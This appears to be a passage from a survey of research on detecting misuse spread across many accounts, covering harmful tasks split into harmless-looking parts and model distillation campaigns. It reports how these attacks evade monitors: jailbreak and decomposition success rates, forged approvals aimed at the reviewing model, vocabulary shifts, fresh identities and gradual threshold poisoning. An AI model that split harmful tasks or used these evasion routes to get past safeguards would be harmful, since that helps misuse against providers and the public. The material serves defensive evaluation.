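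One of Khilar's formulas failed for a similar reason. It treats harmless groups as independent and predicts that each additional group makes a campaign harder to notice. But on real chatbot conversations, the threshold for the paper's main score stayed flat as the population grew.

Traffic also changes. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2011) that many networks constantly add and remove machines and services, which would make honest connections fail more often. If an ordinary source's success rate falls from 80% to 60% and the defender doesn't update the test, the share of ordinary sources it eventually flags rises from 0.4% to about 16%. A provider that counted refusals would have the same problem after releasing a more cautious model.

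The square-root bound is even more sensitive, because the 51 extra requests are only 0.26% of the traffic. If an exam season raised the share of mathematics questions from 1.48% to 1.74%, harmless accounts would look exactly like the campaign. On real data, thresholds that Khilar set once raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. Updating the thresholds regularly helps, but a campaign that grows slowly can then become part of what the detector treats as normal.

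Finally, the formulas depend on what counts as one account. Khilar used a public collection of chatbot conversations and treated each scrambled network address as an account, although people can share or change addresses. The estimates of 1.48% and 0.25% come from these data, so they may not hold for businesses that use an API. Khilar's tests also included only accounts with at least five or ten requests a week, depending on the test, so they would have excluded the invoice fraudster's accounts, which made three requests each.

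## Experiments on harmful tasks split across accounts

Experiments on split tasks work like Gates's tests on port scans. Researchers create the campaigns themselves, mix them with harmless conversations and count how many a monitor finds.

### How much a split task helps an attacker

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a 2025 paper by Brown and colleagues, assumes an attacker who runs their own copy of a weak model without safeguards and can also query a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, the strong model answers those, and the weak model combines the answers. The attacker's gain, which the paper calls misuse uplift, is the share of questions answered correctly this way minus the share the weak model answers correctly alone.

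Measuring the gain requires questions that the weak model cannot answer and the strong model refuses to answer. Brown and colleagues had a model write 4,800 candidate multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and kept the 50 that met three conditions: several strong models agreed on the answer, a model with safety training refused the question, and weak models mostly got it wrong.

The table shows the share of these questions that each strong model helped answer correctly. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals.

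| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly. It made little difference with o3-mini, which answered most of the questions anyway. The gains were smaller on a separate set of cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

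Brown and colleagues then tested how easily a filter could recognise the parts of split tasks. They measured AUC, the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. Llama Guard, a free model that labels text as safe or unsafe, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless prompts were parts of biology questions that models answer freely, so the filter could not succeed just by recognising the subject.

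The paper's main defence, the store of each user's most suspicious prompts, raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard. Even at 0.86, a random harmless user looks more suspicious than a random attacker about one time in seven. False alarms also increased considerably when attackers mixed in many harmless prompts. Split tasks could therefore often escape even a monitor that knew which prompts came from the same user.

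Each part of a harmful task may raise little suspicion on its own. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The tasks included tampering with audit records, and a model split each one into about six parts. Agents refused the whole tasks far more often than the parts. Three filtering models, which saw each part alone, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. A filter with a 3% chance of flagging each part, independently of the others, would flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks.

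### A monitor that groups requests by meaning

In their 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues dropped the assumption that a provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. They first built a program that divides an attack among agents that each see only a small part of it, as the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign reportedly did. A weak model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the whole task and assigns parts of it to separate GPT-5.2 agents.

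The tasks were practice exercises in computer security, in which the solver breaks into a test system or program to find hidden text. On ten hard exercises, the weak model solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. GLM-5, a stronger model, solved 90% both alone and with agents that received disguised parts of the task. Splitting a task therefore helps mainly when the attacker's own model is much weaker than the provider's. An ordinary monitor that judged each conversation separately caught nearly every attack split into steps within one conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among separate agents.

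The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
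4. Each cluster stores its most suspicious conversations and discards duplicates.
5. If the request looks fairly suspicious by itself, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a second language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious conversations. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster is suspicious enough for the second model to read when its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and at least k of its conversations exceed a minimum score. Suppose k is 5, the threshold is 2 and the minimum is 0.3. If five conversations from different accounts each score 0.45, their total is 2.25, so the second model reads them. An ordinary monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would have let all five pass. Brown and colleagues instruct the second model to treat similar attack steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

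The invoice fraud would not reach the second model. Its requests score 0.1 each, so no conversation reaches the minimum and the top five add up to only 0.5. Lowering both limits enough to catch it would also send every cluster of payment reminders to the second model. The method adds up weak suspicion across accounts, so each part of a task has to look somewhat suspicious on its own.

Better scoring in the first step could help with parts that contain only a faint trace of harm. At the same false-alarm limit, Alfano and colleagues' detector caught about 20 percentage points more of the harmful pieces of sessions than a monitor that read only the text. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, for both scoring and review, so current models might do better at either step.

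### Why the second model does not read everything

A provider could instead give one model the complete log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with giving the same model the fifty most suspicious fragments, using two sets of 54 scenarios. In the harder set, a program had reworded the attacks so that no single session gave them away. On that set, the model lost about half its recall when it read the complete log, even though the log fitted easily within the amount of text it could process. Recall held up only when the model read the selected fragments. The test was small and used models from one company, but it supports filtering the traffic before a language model reads it.

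Filtering also makes the monitor affordable. Let N be the number of earlier conversations, M the number of clusters and d the length of an embedding. Regrouping all conversations after every request would take on the order of d × N² operations, and comparing the new request with every earlier conversation would take d × N. Brown and colleagues compare it only with the cluster centres and then sort the results, so the cost per request is roughly

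a fixed cost for scoring + (d × M + M log M) + q × C,

where C is the cost of a review by the second model, and q is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise.

If embeddings have 1,000 numbers, comparing the request with a million earlier conversations takes a billion multiplications. Comparing it with the centres of 10,000 clusters takes ten million, and sorting adds little. A review takes far more computation than either, but few requests need one. About 99% of requests took little longer than they would have with an ordinary monitor.

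### Recall and false alarms in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues inserted fifty harmful security tasks, each split across accounts, into recordings of harmless coding and web conversations. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. One mixture at the 100-to-1 ratio contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The researchers repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. The two monitors they compared used the same scoring model, so the comparison isolates the effect of pooling evidence across accounts.

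The table gives recall by campaign and false alarms by harmless conversation, and one refusal is enough to count in either.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Per-account | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-account | 55% | 1.47% |

Pooling evidence raised recall by 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller mixture and by about 11 in the larger one. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, although these two mixtures do not clearly show this trend. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

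The per-account monitor's 55% to 75% may be surprising, since a similar monitor caught only about 20% of divided attacks in the earlier test. This is possibly because one refusal is enough, and each additional part creates another chance for one.

A false-alarm rate of 1.47% means the monitor wrongly refused something in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. Even if it had also refused something in all 272 harmful ones, about 60% of the conversations with a refusal would have been harmless. At a provider with a million harmless conversations a day, the same rate would lead to wrongful refusals in 14,700 of them.

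The rate could also be higher for customers whose work resembles the attacks. Brown and colleagues chose a policy that allows defensive security work but forbids the security exercises, which students and professionals practise on every day. The researchers say they are not arguing that providers should refuse these exercises. They also warn the second model in its instructions that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

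### How far an attack gets before detection

Brown and colleagues also counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before detection. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a more sensitive setting of the cross-account monitor reached 85.0% recall and reduced their measure for the slowest cases from 37.2 steps to 25.4. They therefore say the monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. This setting wrongly refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the per-account monitor would have had a false-alarm rate of 9.01% at the same recall.

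The improvement combines catching more campaigns with catching them sooner. Brown and colleagues count a missed campaign at its full length, so catching more campaigns lowers the figure even if the monitor is no faster on those it would have caught anyway. 25 harmful steps can still be a large part of an attack.

Timing a warning well is difficult even within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. It counted a warning as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The best type of monitor distinguished split tasks from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95, but every configuration was poor at placing its first warning inside that window.

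### Two months of deliberate attacks

The six people who spent two months attacking the 2026 monitor made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and erase the monitor's memory of their earlier attempts. Real attackers would normally have none of these advantages.

Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses. Changes in vocabulary could scatter the parts of one task across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, they let a request draw on several related clusters, removed duplicates, and ranked the stored conversations by how suspicious they were.

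The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the second model with forged evidence, such as fake approvals. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. As related activity accumulated in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag both divided attacks and ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused their material. Additional text within one conversation stopped improving detection after the first few thousand words. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts can still hide evidence and complete some of a task.

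### What stands in for a target

Set covering relies on a numbered list of addresses and ports. The 2026 monitor instead compares requests by meaning. It can measure the distance between any two requests, but it has no list of everything an attacker could ask for, so a provider cannot calculate coverage or look for gaps.

The two approaches also rely on opposite patterns. Set covering links sources with different targets that fit together, while clustering links similar requests. In the invoice fraud, the German translation and the sorted address list complement each other, but embedding-based clustering would probably put them in separate clusters of mostly honest requests. Brown and colleagues argue that parts of a security attack share subtle features because they serve the same objective, but the effect of changes in vocabulary suggests that some of those features are superficial.

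Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TwinGate* that parts of one harmful task can have almost no similarity in an ordinary embedding. They therefore trained an embedding model to place parts with the same harmful aim close together and keep harmless requests at a distance. The training data contained parts of thousands of harmful tasks, with a complete description of each task to connect its parts. The system refuses a request that is close enough to an earlier one in this new embedding. To limit false alarms, it first checks an ordinary embedding for an almost identical earlier request and, if it finds one, repeats the earlier decision.

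On tasks the model had not seen in training, TwinGate refused at least one part of about 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It used no account data. In one test, the first refusal came on average at part 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. TwinGate's false-alarm rate is measured per request, while the 2026 monitor's is measured per conversation.

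A checklist could also replace the list of addresses. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list the components that a type of attack requires. A language model reads the assistant's answers in each session and marks the components they contain. The marks accumulate, and the system flags a user who has collected a large enough share of a list. As with scanned addresses, a provider can calculate coverage, and repeated components don't increase it.

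In 336 test cases, Magnet had a recall of 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for judging each session separately. Based on its published scores, about 95% of its alarms were correct, close to the 96% for the separate judgements. It can detect only attacks that someone has written a list for, and it assumes that all the sessions belong to one known user.

Extending the checklist to many accounts brings back the grouping problem. If a provider kept one checklist for all its customers, requests from unconnected people would soon complete it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, using a checklist that always recognised the components correctly. A single checklist for all customers stopped every attack but refused about 22% of harmless requests for the same components. A separate checklist for each group of requests that the provider could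 link refused no harmless requests, but it stopped no attacks because the attacker used a new identity for each part.

### Harmless users who want the same parts

Detection of split tasks has a limit similar to Khilar's, which comes from harmless groups that behave like a campaign. According to the same August 2026 paper, three accounts that request three parts of a harmful task may belong to one operator or to three strangers, and the provider's log can be identical in both cases.

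Stopping such attacks causes more wrong refusals when more harmless users request the same parts. Suppose a task needs a part that nine harmless users also request, and the provider cannot distinguish their requests from the attacker's. Refusing all ten requests stops the attack but wrongly refuses nine users. If the provider does this only one time in ten, it stops 10% of attacks and makes an average of 0.9 wrong refusals per attack.

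For several tasks, let D be the number of harmless lookalike requests for the cheapest part to block in each task, added up over all the tasks. If the provider accepts B wrong refusals on average and protects all the tasks equally, the attacker's success rate is at least

1 − B/D.

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions, for which D is 1,998. If a provider refuses at most 1% of these requests, or about 114, the formula implies that the attacker still succeeds about 94% of the time, even against an ideal defence and with only one attempt at each part.

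The result changes if honest customers return through accounts the provider recognises, while the attacker uses new ones. In the most favourable arrangement, an ideal defence could stop every attack while refusing only about 0.8% of the harmless lookalikes. When attackers could try again after a refusal, their success rate rose to 37% with two attempts per part and 92% with sixteen.

The researchers also tested working monitors, allowing them to wrongly refuse at most 1% of lookalikes and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Their adaptation of the 2026 clustering monitor blocked nothing within these limits. Its scores separated requests for the relevant functions from unrelated traffic very well (AUC 0.97), but could not separate the attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same functions (AUC 0.50). TwinGate, which has the same lead author as this study, also blocked no attacks within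 both limits. With only the lookalike limit applied, it refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

These findings are consistent with the higher recall that Brown and colleagues measured, because their monitor read whole conversations, including what the agents did, while the adapted version saw only requests. They also accepted more false alarms and used ordinary coding and web conversations as the harmless background, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately filled theirs with requests for the same functions that the attackers needed. How well a cross-account monitor works in practice therefore depends on how often honest customers ask for those functions. Neither experiment measured this, and Sun and colleagues point out that public collections of conversations contain no reliable links between accounts and do not show who combines the answers.

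## Experiments on copying a model through many accounts

A distillation campaign leaves far more text in a provider's records than a split task does. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that spreading the requests over many accounts can still defeat defences that monitor each user separately. Researchers have therefore studied what a provider can learn from the text of all requests together when payment, network and device data do not link any of the accounts.

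Providers run their own detectors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. But companies have published little about how they link accounts, so the detailed measurements come from outside researchers using public data.

### Comparing batches of traffic

Someone copying a model may send requests that each look ordinary but together change the overall mix of subjects. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that looks for such a change in batches of 1,500 requests. The detector ignores which account sent each request, so a batch may come from one account or from hundreds.

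The detector converts each request into an embedding and gives every pair of embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1. It then compares the incoming batch with a batch of past requests that the provider believes to be harmless, using a measure that statisticians call the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

average similarity within the incoming batch + average similarity within the harmless batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches.

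If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. Suppose many incoming requests concern medicine, so their average similarity is 0.50. If the average is 0.30 within the harmless batch and 0.28 between the batches, the result is 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28, or 0.24.

Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. They then scored each incoming batch against twenty harmless batches and averaged the results. Only 0.3% of harmless batches raised an alarm. The rate was 5.3% with a single comparison, probably because averaging removes much of the random variation.

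The experiments covered fourteen combinations of attack requests and harmless requests. The attack requests were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. The detector caught every batch in which attack requests made up at least 25%. It caught 93.7% of batches when they made up 10%, and 59.0% when they made up 5%.

Larger batches make a low share easier to detect. On five of the combinations, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with batches of 100 requests to 74.4% with batches of 1,500, because 75 unusual requests among 1,500 are easier to distinguish from random variation than five among 100. A rival method caught 70.5% of batches at the 5% share, but it also flagged 14.2% of harmless batches.

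Most of the harmless requests came from public datasets on narrow subjects, such as film reviews or news, while a provider's traffic would be much more varied. A provider with 100 million requests a day would have about 67,000 batches a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 200 false alarms a day. If attack requests made up 5% of that traffic, there would be five million of them a day, whereas the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February came to about 16 million exchanges in total. The detector would therefore work better on a suspicious part of the traffic than on all of it. Even then, an alarm identifies only a batch, and the provider still has to find the accounts.

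### Finding accounts that deviate in the same direction

Khilar tested a version of the batch detector on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It caught 60% of plain distillation campaigns but raised an alarm in 11.6% of harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. Real users change subjects from week to week, and the detector cannot distinguish these changes from a campaign.

Khilar's own monitor looks for a group of accounts instead of a change in the whole traffic. Each week it goes through five steps:

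1. It converts every request into an embedding and summarises each account's subjects as a few hundred numbers. Requests on one subject add up to large numbers, while requests on scattered subjects mostly cancel out.
2. It compares each account with the traffic of the previous four weeks and records how the account deviates. A popular subject counts for little, because many people ask about it anyway.
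3. It searches for accounts whose deviations point in the same direction and selects the most coherent group.
4. It scores how strongly the group concentrates on one subject.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in almost all past weeks.

In an early version, accounts with large deviations dominated the third step. A student who asks only about chemistry could attract more attention than fifty colluding accounts that mix maths problems with ordinary requests. Khilar corrected this by scaling all deviations to the same length and no longer comparing each account with itself. The monitor also subtracts the movement all accounts share in a given week.

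Suppose a deviation consists of two numbers, one for extra maths and one for extra chemistry. Two colluding accounts have deviations of (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the chemistry student has (0, 9). The student's deviation is almost three times as long as theirs. When all three are scaled to the same length, the colluding accounts have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the student's similarities to them are 0.32 and −0.32. Ordinary requests shorten a colluding account's deviation but change its direction much less.

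The score in the fourth step compares how concentrated a group's requests are on a broad subject with how concentrated they are on nearly identical wording. If the requests are 40 times as concentrated on a subject as unrelated requests would be, but only 1.5 times as concentrated in wording, the score is the natural logarithm of 40/1.5, or 3.3. A company script that repeatedly sends almost the same prompt might have values of 40 and 20, for a score of only 0.7.

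With this score, the monitor apparently detects any group that concentrates on a subject few other users ask about, whatever the group's purpose. Khilar expected the score to work because distillers usually remove near-duplicates from their prompts, but further tests contradicted that explanation. Adding exact repeats lowered detection only from 79% to 73%, and the monitor caught maths questions written by people more often than machine-generated ones.

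### Why shuffled data give false thresholds

Deciding whether a group is unusual requires knowing how coherent the most coherent harmless group normally is. A common shortcut is to create artificial weeks by drawing accounts at random from many past weeks or by shuffling requests among accounts, so that any remaining coherence should be due to chance.

The shortcut fails because real users can be coherent for reasons other than chance. Suppose twenty students have the same homework in one week, and the provider pools eight past weeks of 300 accounts each, then draws artificial weeks of 300 accounts from the pool. An artificial week contains only 2.5 of the twenty students on average, so the threshold comes out too low and the next real class sets off the alarm.

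Khilar measured the effect in a simulation with invented groups of harmless users. When the simulation built artificial weeks by drawing accounts individually, one detector raised an alarm in 31% of harmless weeks and another in all of them. Drawing whole past weeks instead kept the classes and company scripts together and reduced the rate to 0.6%.

Khilar also used shuffling to measure how much harmless users coordinate. In the first test period, the strongest pattern shared among accounts was 1.14 times as strong in real weeks as in shuffled ones, so coordination was barely above chance. In the later period it was 2.22 times as strong, or 3.06 times with another embedding model. A provider therefore has to keep measuring how similar its harmless users are.

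### Results on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on conversations from April 2023 to April 2024 and repeatedly adjusted it after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, which tends to make such results too optimistic. For the main evaluation, Khilar therefore fixed every setting in advance and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

In each test, fifty colluding accounts replaced harmless ones. Together they sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 each, which matched the volume of typical accounts. A campaign counted as caught only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and stayed silent on the same traffic without it. Khilar compared three kinds of campaign:

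- **Plain** campaigns sent maths problems from a public training dataset.
- **Mixed** campaigns replaced half of those problems with ordinary users' prompts.
- The **least detectable** campaigns consisted entirely of real users' prompts, but half were about maths, compared with about 1.5% in normal traffic.

The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm. The first version of the monitor selects accounts by the size of their deviations, and the second selects them by the direction of their deviations alone. The third also uses direction but scores up to twenty groups and keeps the highest score.

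| Traffic | By size | By direction | Up to twenty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless weeks (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Mixed campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The monitor that uses direction alone caught 50% to 57% of mixed campaigns, depending on which prompts Khilar drew. It caught 89% with another embedding model and 96% in larger groups of 260 to 469 accounts. Pooling accounts made a large difference, since tests that judged accounts separately caught at most 1% of plain campaigns in the earlier development weeks.

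Scoring twenty groups did not help detect mixed campaigns because it also gave harmless users twenty chances to produce a high score. The threshold had to rise to compensate, and the colluding accounts' scores no longer exceeded it.

The false-alarm rates were about twice the intended 1%, but they are based on very few cases. All the alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks, so the rate could be noticeably different in another summer.

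The monitor usually scored the least detectable campaign higher than harmless traffic (AUC 0.97), but seldom high enough to cross the threshold. A test that adds up scores over several weeks might catch it, although Khilar did not try this. Part of the difference in scores may come from how Khilar built the colluding accounts. Each received prompts from many different people and so covered more subjects than a real user would. Accounts filled with random real prompts, with no extra maths prompts, also scored higher than harmless traffic (AUC 0.88).

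### What disguise costs the copier

A campaign that avoids detection may still fail if the copy learns very little from its requests. Khilar trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained from 3,000 requests.

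| Campaign | Gain | Share caught by the direction monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4 points | 100% |
| Mixed | 7.6 points | 50–96% |
| Maths problems rewritten to resemble users' messages | 4.4 points | about 0% |
| Least detectable | 2.2 points | at most 4% |

Every campaign that escaped detection lost at least 58% of the plain campaign's gain. Khilar attributes this to a shortage of prompts that are both useful and typical of real users. A language model rewrote 5,000 maths problems in users' style, but a classifier accepted only 7.9% of them as resembling real messages. The rewriting model was small, and a current model might do much better. A relay would not face this shortage, because its customers supply real requests.

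Mixing in ordinary prompts weakened the distiller's model less. These prompts taught it nothing about maths, so a model trained on a mixed campaign learned about as much as one trained on a plain campaign half the size. A distiller who can pay for twice as many requests can make up the loss.

How much less a copy learns from disguised prompts also depends on what it can already do. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and nothing more from 900. Khilar thinks the model already knew the maths and learned only the expected answer format. It learned just as well from disguised prompts as from plain ones.

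These results come from one model that could not already do the task, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign. The gains from undetected campaigns amount to 4 to 18 more correct answers out of 400. The training answers came from datasets and old chat records, while a real distiller would collect them from a much stronger model.

Liu and colleagues also tested a different task, copying a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When the copier chose requests that resembled harmless traffic, the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. With attack requests making up 5% of a batch, this disguise lowered the detection rate from 84% to between 70% and 78%. Once they made up 10%, the detector caught every batch despite the disguise.

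How well a defence seems to work depends on what researchers assume about the attacker. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show this for defences that alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training. They ask researchers to state how many requests the attacker can send, what other data the attacker has and how the attacker uses the API. For example, an attacker with plenty of data from elsewhere might need only a few undetected requests.

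Early detection may also come too late. In Khilar's experiment, the monitor detected a plain campaign after its first week, when the copy had already gained 8.8 points. That is more than half of the 15.9 points it would have gained from 10,000 requests over about six weeks. A distiller training a large model needs far more data, so a week of undetected requests might matter less.

### Customers who test a model

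Before buying access to a model, companies often test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If several employees share the work, their accounts send many questions on the same subject, as a distiller's accounts do.

Khilar simulated harmless customers who ran a maths benchmark from three or ten accounts. The version of the monitor that selects accounts by size raised an alarm in 87% to 88% of these tests, slightly more often than it did for plain distillation. The direction monitor flagged every run from ten accounts but only 34% of runs from three, because it needs many accounts that agree. In the development weeks, a benchmark covering many subjects set off an alarm in 2% to 7% of tests.

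The false-alarm rate of 1.9% therefore applies only to a provider whose traffic resembles the harmless weeks of WildChat. WildChat contains consumers' conversations, and benchmark runs are probably more common among API customers. Staff can use an alarm to choose which accounts to review, but it is weak evidence that the accounts' owners are copying the model.

### Past data that already contain the campaign

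Both detectors learn from past traffic, which may already contain part of a campaign.

Liu and colleagues added attack requests to the supposedly harmless reference data. When attack requests made up 1% of the reference data, detection of batches with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5%, detection fell to 0.3% and the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%, because the reference data now had the same mixture as the attack batches, which made those batches look normal and harmless ones look unusual.

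Khilar tested a campaign that grew gradually over eight weeks. The direction monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the rate for the version that scores twenty groups fell from 89% to zero. A longer history gives little protection, because a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms depends on the highest 1% of past scores. One contaminated week among 31 is about 3% of the history, which is enough to set the threshold.

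A provider can keep an old copy of its reference data and thresholds for comparison. In the development weeks, this raised detection of a gradual campaign from 12% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate was 5.2%. An old copy also becomes less accurate as customers' interests change.

### When few accounts collude

The fifty colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in Khilar's main tests, but they would make up only 0.05% of a provider's 100,000 accounts. Khilar found no usable detector when colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less, because each detector either missed the campaigns or raised too many false alarms.

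To find out why, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into larger populations and kept the campaign the same size. The table shows the share of campaigns caught under ideal conditions, with a threshold that allowed exactly 1% false alarms on the test data. A provider could not set such a threshold in advance.

| Accounts | Colluding share | By size, plain | Up to twenty groups, plain | Up to twenty groups, mixed |
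|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

Even in the largest population, the fifty colluding accounts scored above the threshold every time Khilar gave them to the monitor. The monitor failed because it selected other accounts, usually a harmless group with a stronger common interest. Scoring twenty groups solved much of this problem for plain campaigns, since the colluding accounts were often the second or third most coherent group.

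With thresholds that a provider could set, the false-alarm rate was 5% instead of 1%. In populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, the monitor then caught 53% to 100% of plain campaigns but only 3% to 10% of mixed ones. Detection may be even harder in real populations of this size, because the test populations probably contained too few harmless groups. They combined accounts from different weeks, which breaks up classes and company teams, as shuffling does.

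A provider cannot avoid the problem by dividing its customers at random into small groups, because this also separates the colluding accounts. Khilar tested small groups with one colluding account in each, and every detector failed in all 352 tests.

### Starting from accounts that other records have linked

The search is much easier if the provider already knows some of the colluding accounts, for instance because they share a payment card. Khilar assumed that the provider knew fifteen of the fifty colluding accounts (30%). The monitor then added the fifty accounts whose deviations most resembled those of the known accounts. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, this recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign.

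Those percentages include the 15 accounts the provider already knew about. Only 35 colluding accounts were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts were harmless. The test also assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and could set ideal thresholds. In practice, the provider would have to decide when to stop adding accounts, and the accounts it links through payment data may not be typical of the rest.

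*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses timing to find the remaining accounts. A campaign usually runs several copies of a program, called workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request. A separate program, the dispatcher, chooses the account for each request. If eight workers share forty accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one becomes idle another soon becomes busy. These accounts take turns, unlike the accounts SynchroTrap linked, which acted at the same time.

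To measure this, Khilar divides the variance of the number of requests in progress across the group by the sum of the individual accounts' variances. The ratio is 1 for unconnected accounts. If K workers are each busy a share p of the time and send requests through M accounts at random, it is

(1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

With forty accounts and workers busy 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2. Individual accounts keep starting and stopping, but the total hardly changes.

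To find more members of a known group, the method gives every other account three scores: how often it is busy when the known accounts are idle, how often it starts within a second of a known account finishing (or the reverse), and how often it is busy at the same time as they are. The method then leaves out each known account in turn and checks which score would have identified it. The provider uses the score that works best, so it doesn't need to know in advance which dispatcher the group uses.

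Khilar tested this on three hours of records from Chutes, a platform that runs AI models for many customers. Each hour had 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, and Khilar added simulated groups to them. For four of these groups, knowing 20% of the accounts was enough to rank the rest with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within twenty minutes.

Even when the AUC is high, many of the top-ranked accounts can be wrong if there are many accounts outside the campaign. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, one campaign had an AUC of 0.97, but 28% of the accounts at the top of its ranking did not belong to it. The method was also less accurate for dispatchers that keep using one account until the provider refuses a request, and it did no better than guessing for agents that use one account for a whole task. Khilar found that this way of extending a group was the most fragile of the timing methods against an attacker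 who knew about them.

One of the four groups that the method ranked best was a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. In one hour of the Chutes records, Khilar also found 46 real accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests. Random assignment would have given these counts a standard deviation of about 14, so a program almost certainly used the accounts in rotation. The records do not show who ran the program or whether the platform allowed it.

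### Slowing accounts at random

A provider can also test for a connection by interfering with some of the accounts. If it slows a suspicious group and other accounts then become busier, someone may have moved the work. The increase could also be a coincidence, so Khilar's October paper proposes choosing the weeks at random:

1. The provider selects a group to slow down and a separate set of accounts to watch.
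2. For each of twelve weeks, it decides by a coin toss whether to slow the first group. At least one week must be slow and at least one normal, which leaves 2¹² − 2, or 4,094, possible schedules.
3. After twelve weeks, it calculates how much busier the watched accounts were during or just after the slow weeks.
4. It repeats the calculation for the schedules it could have drawn but did not.

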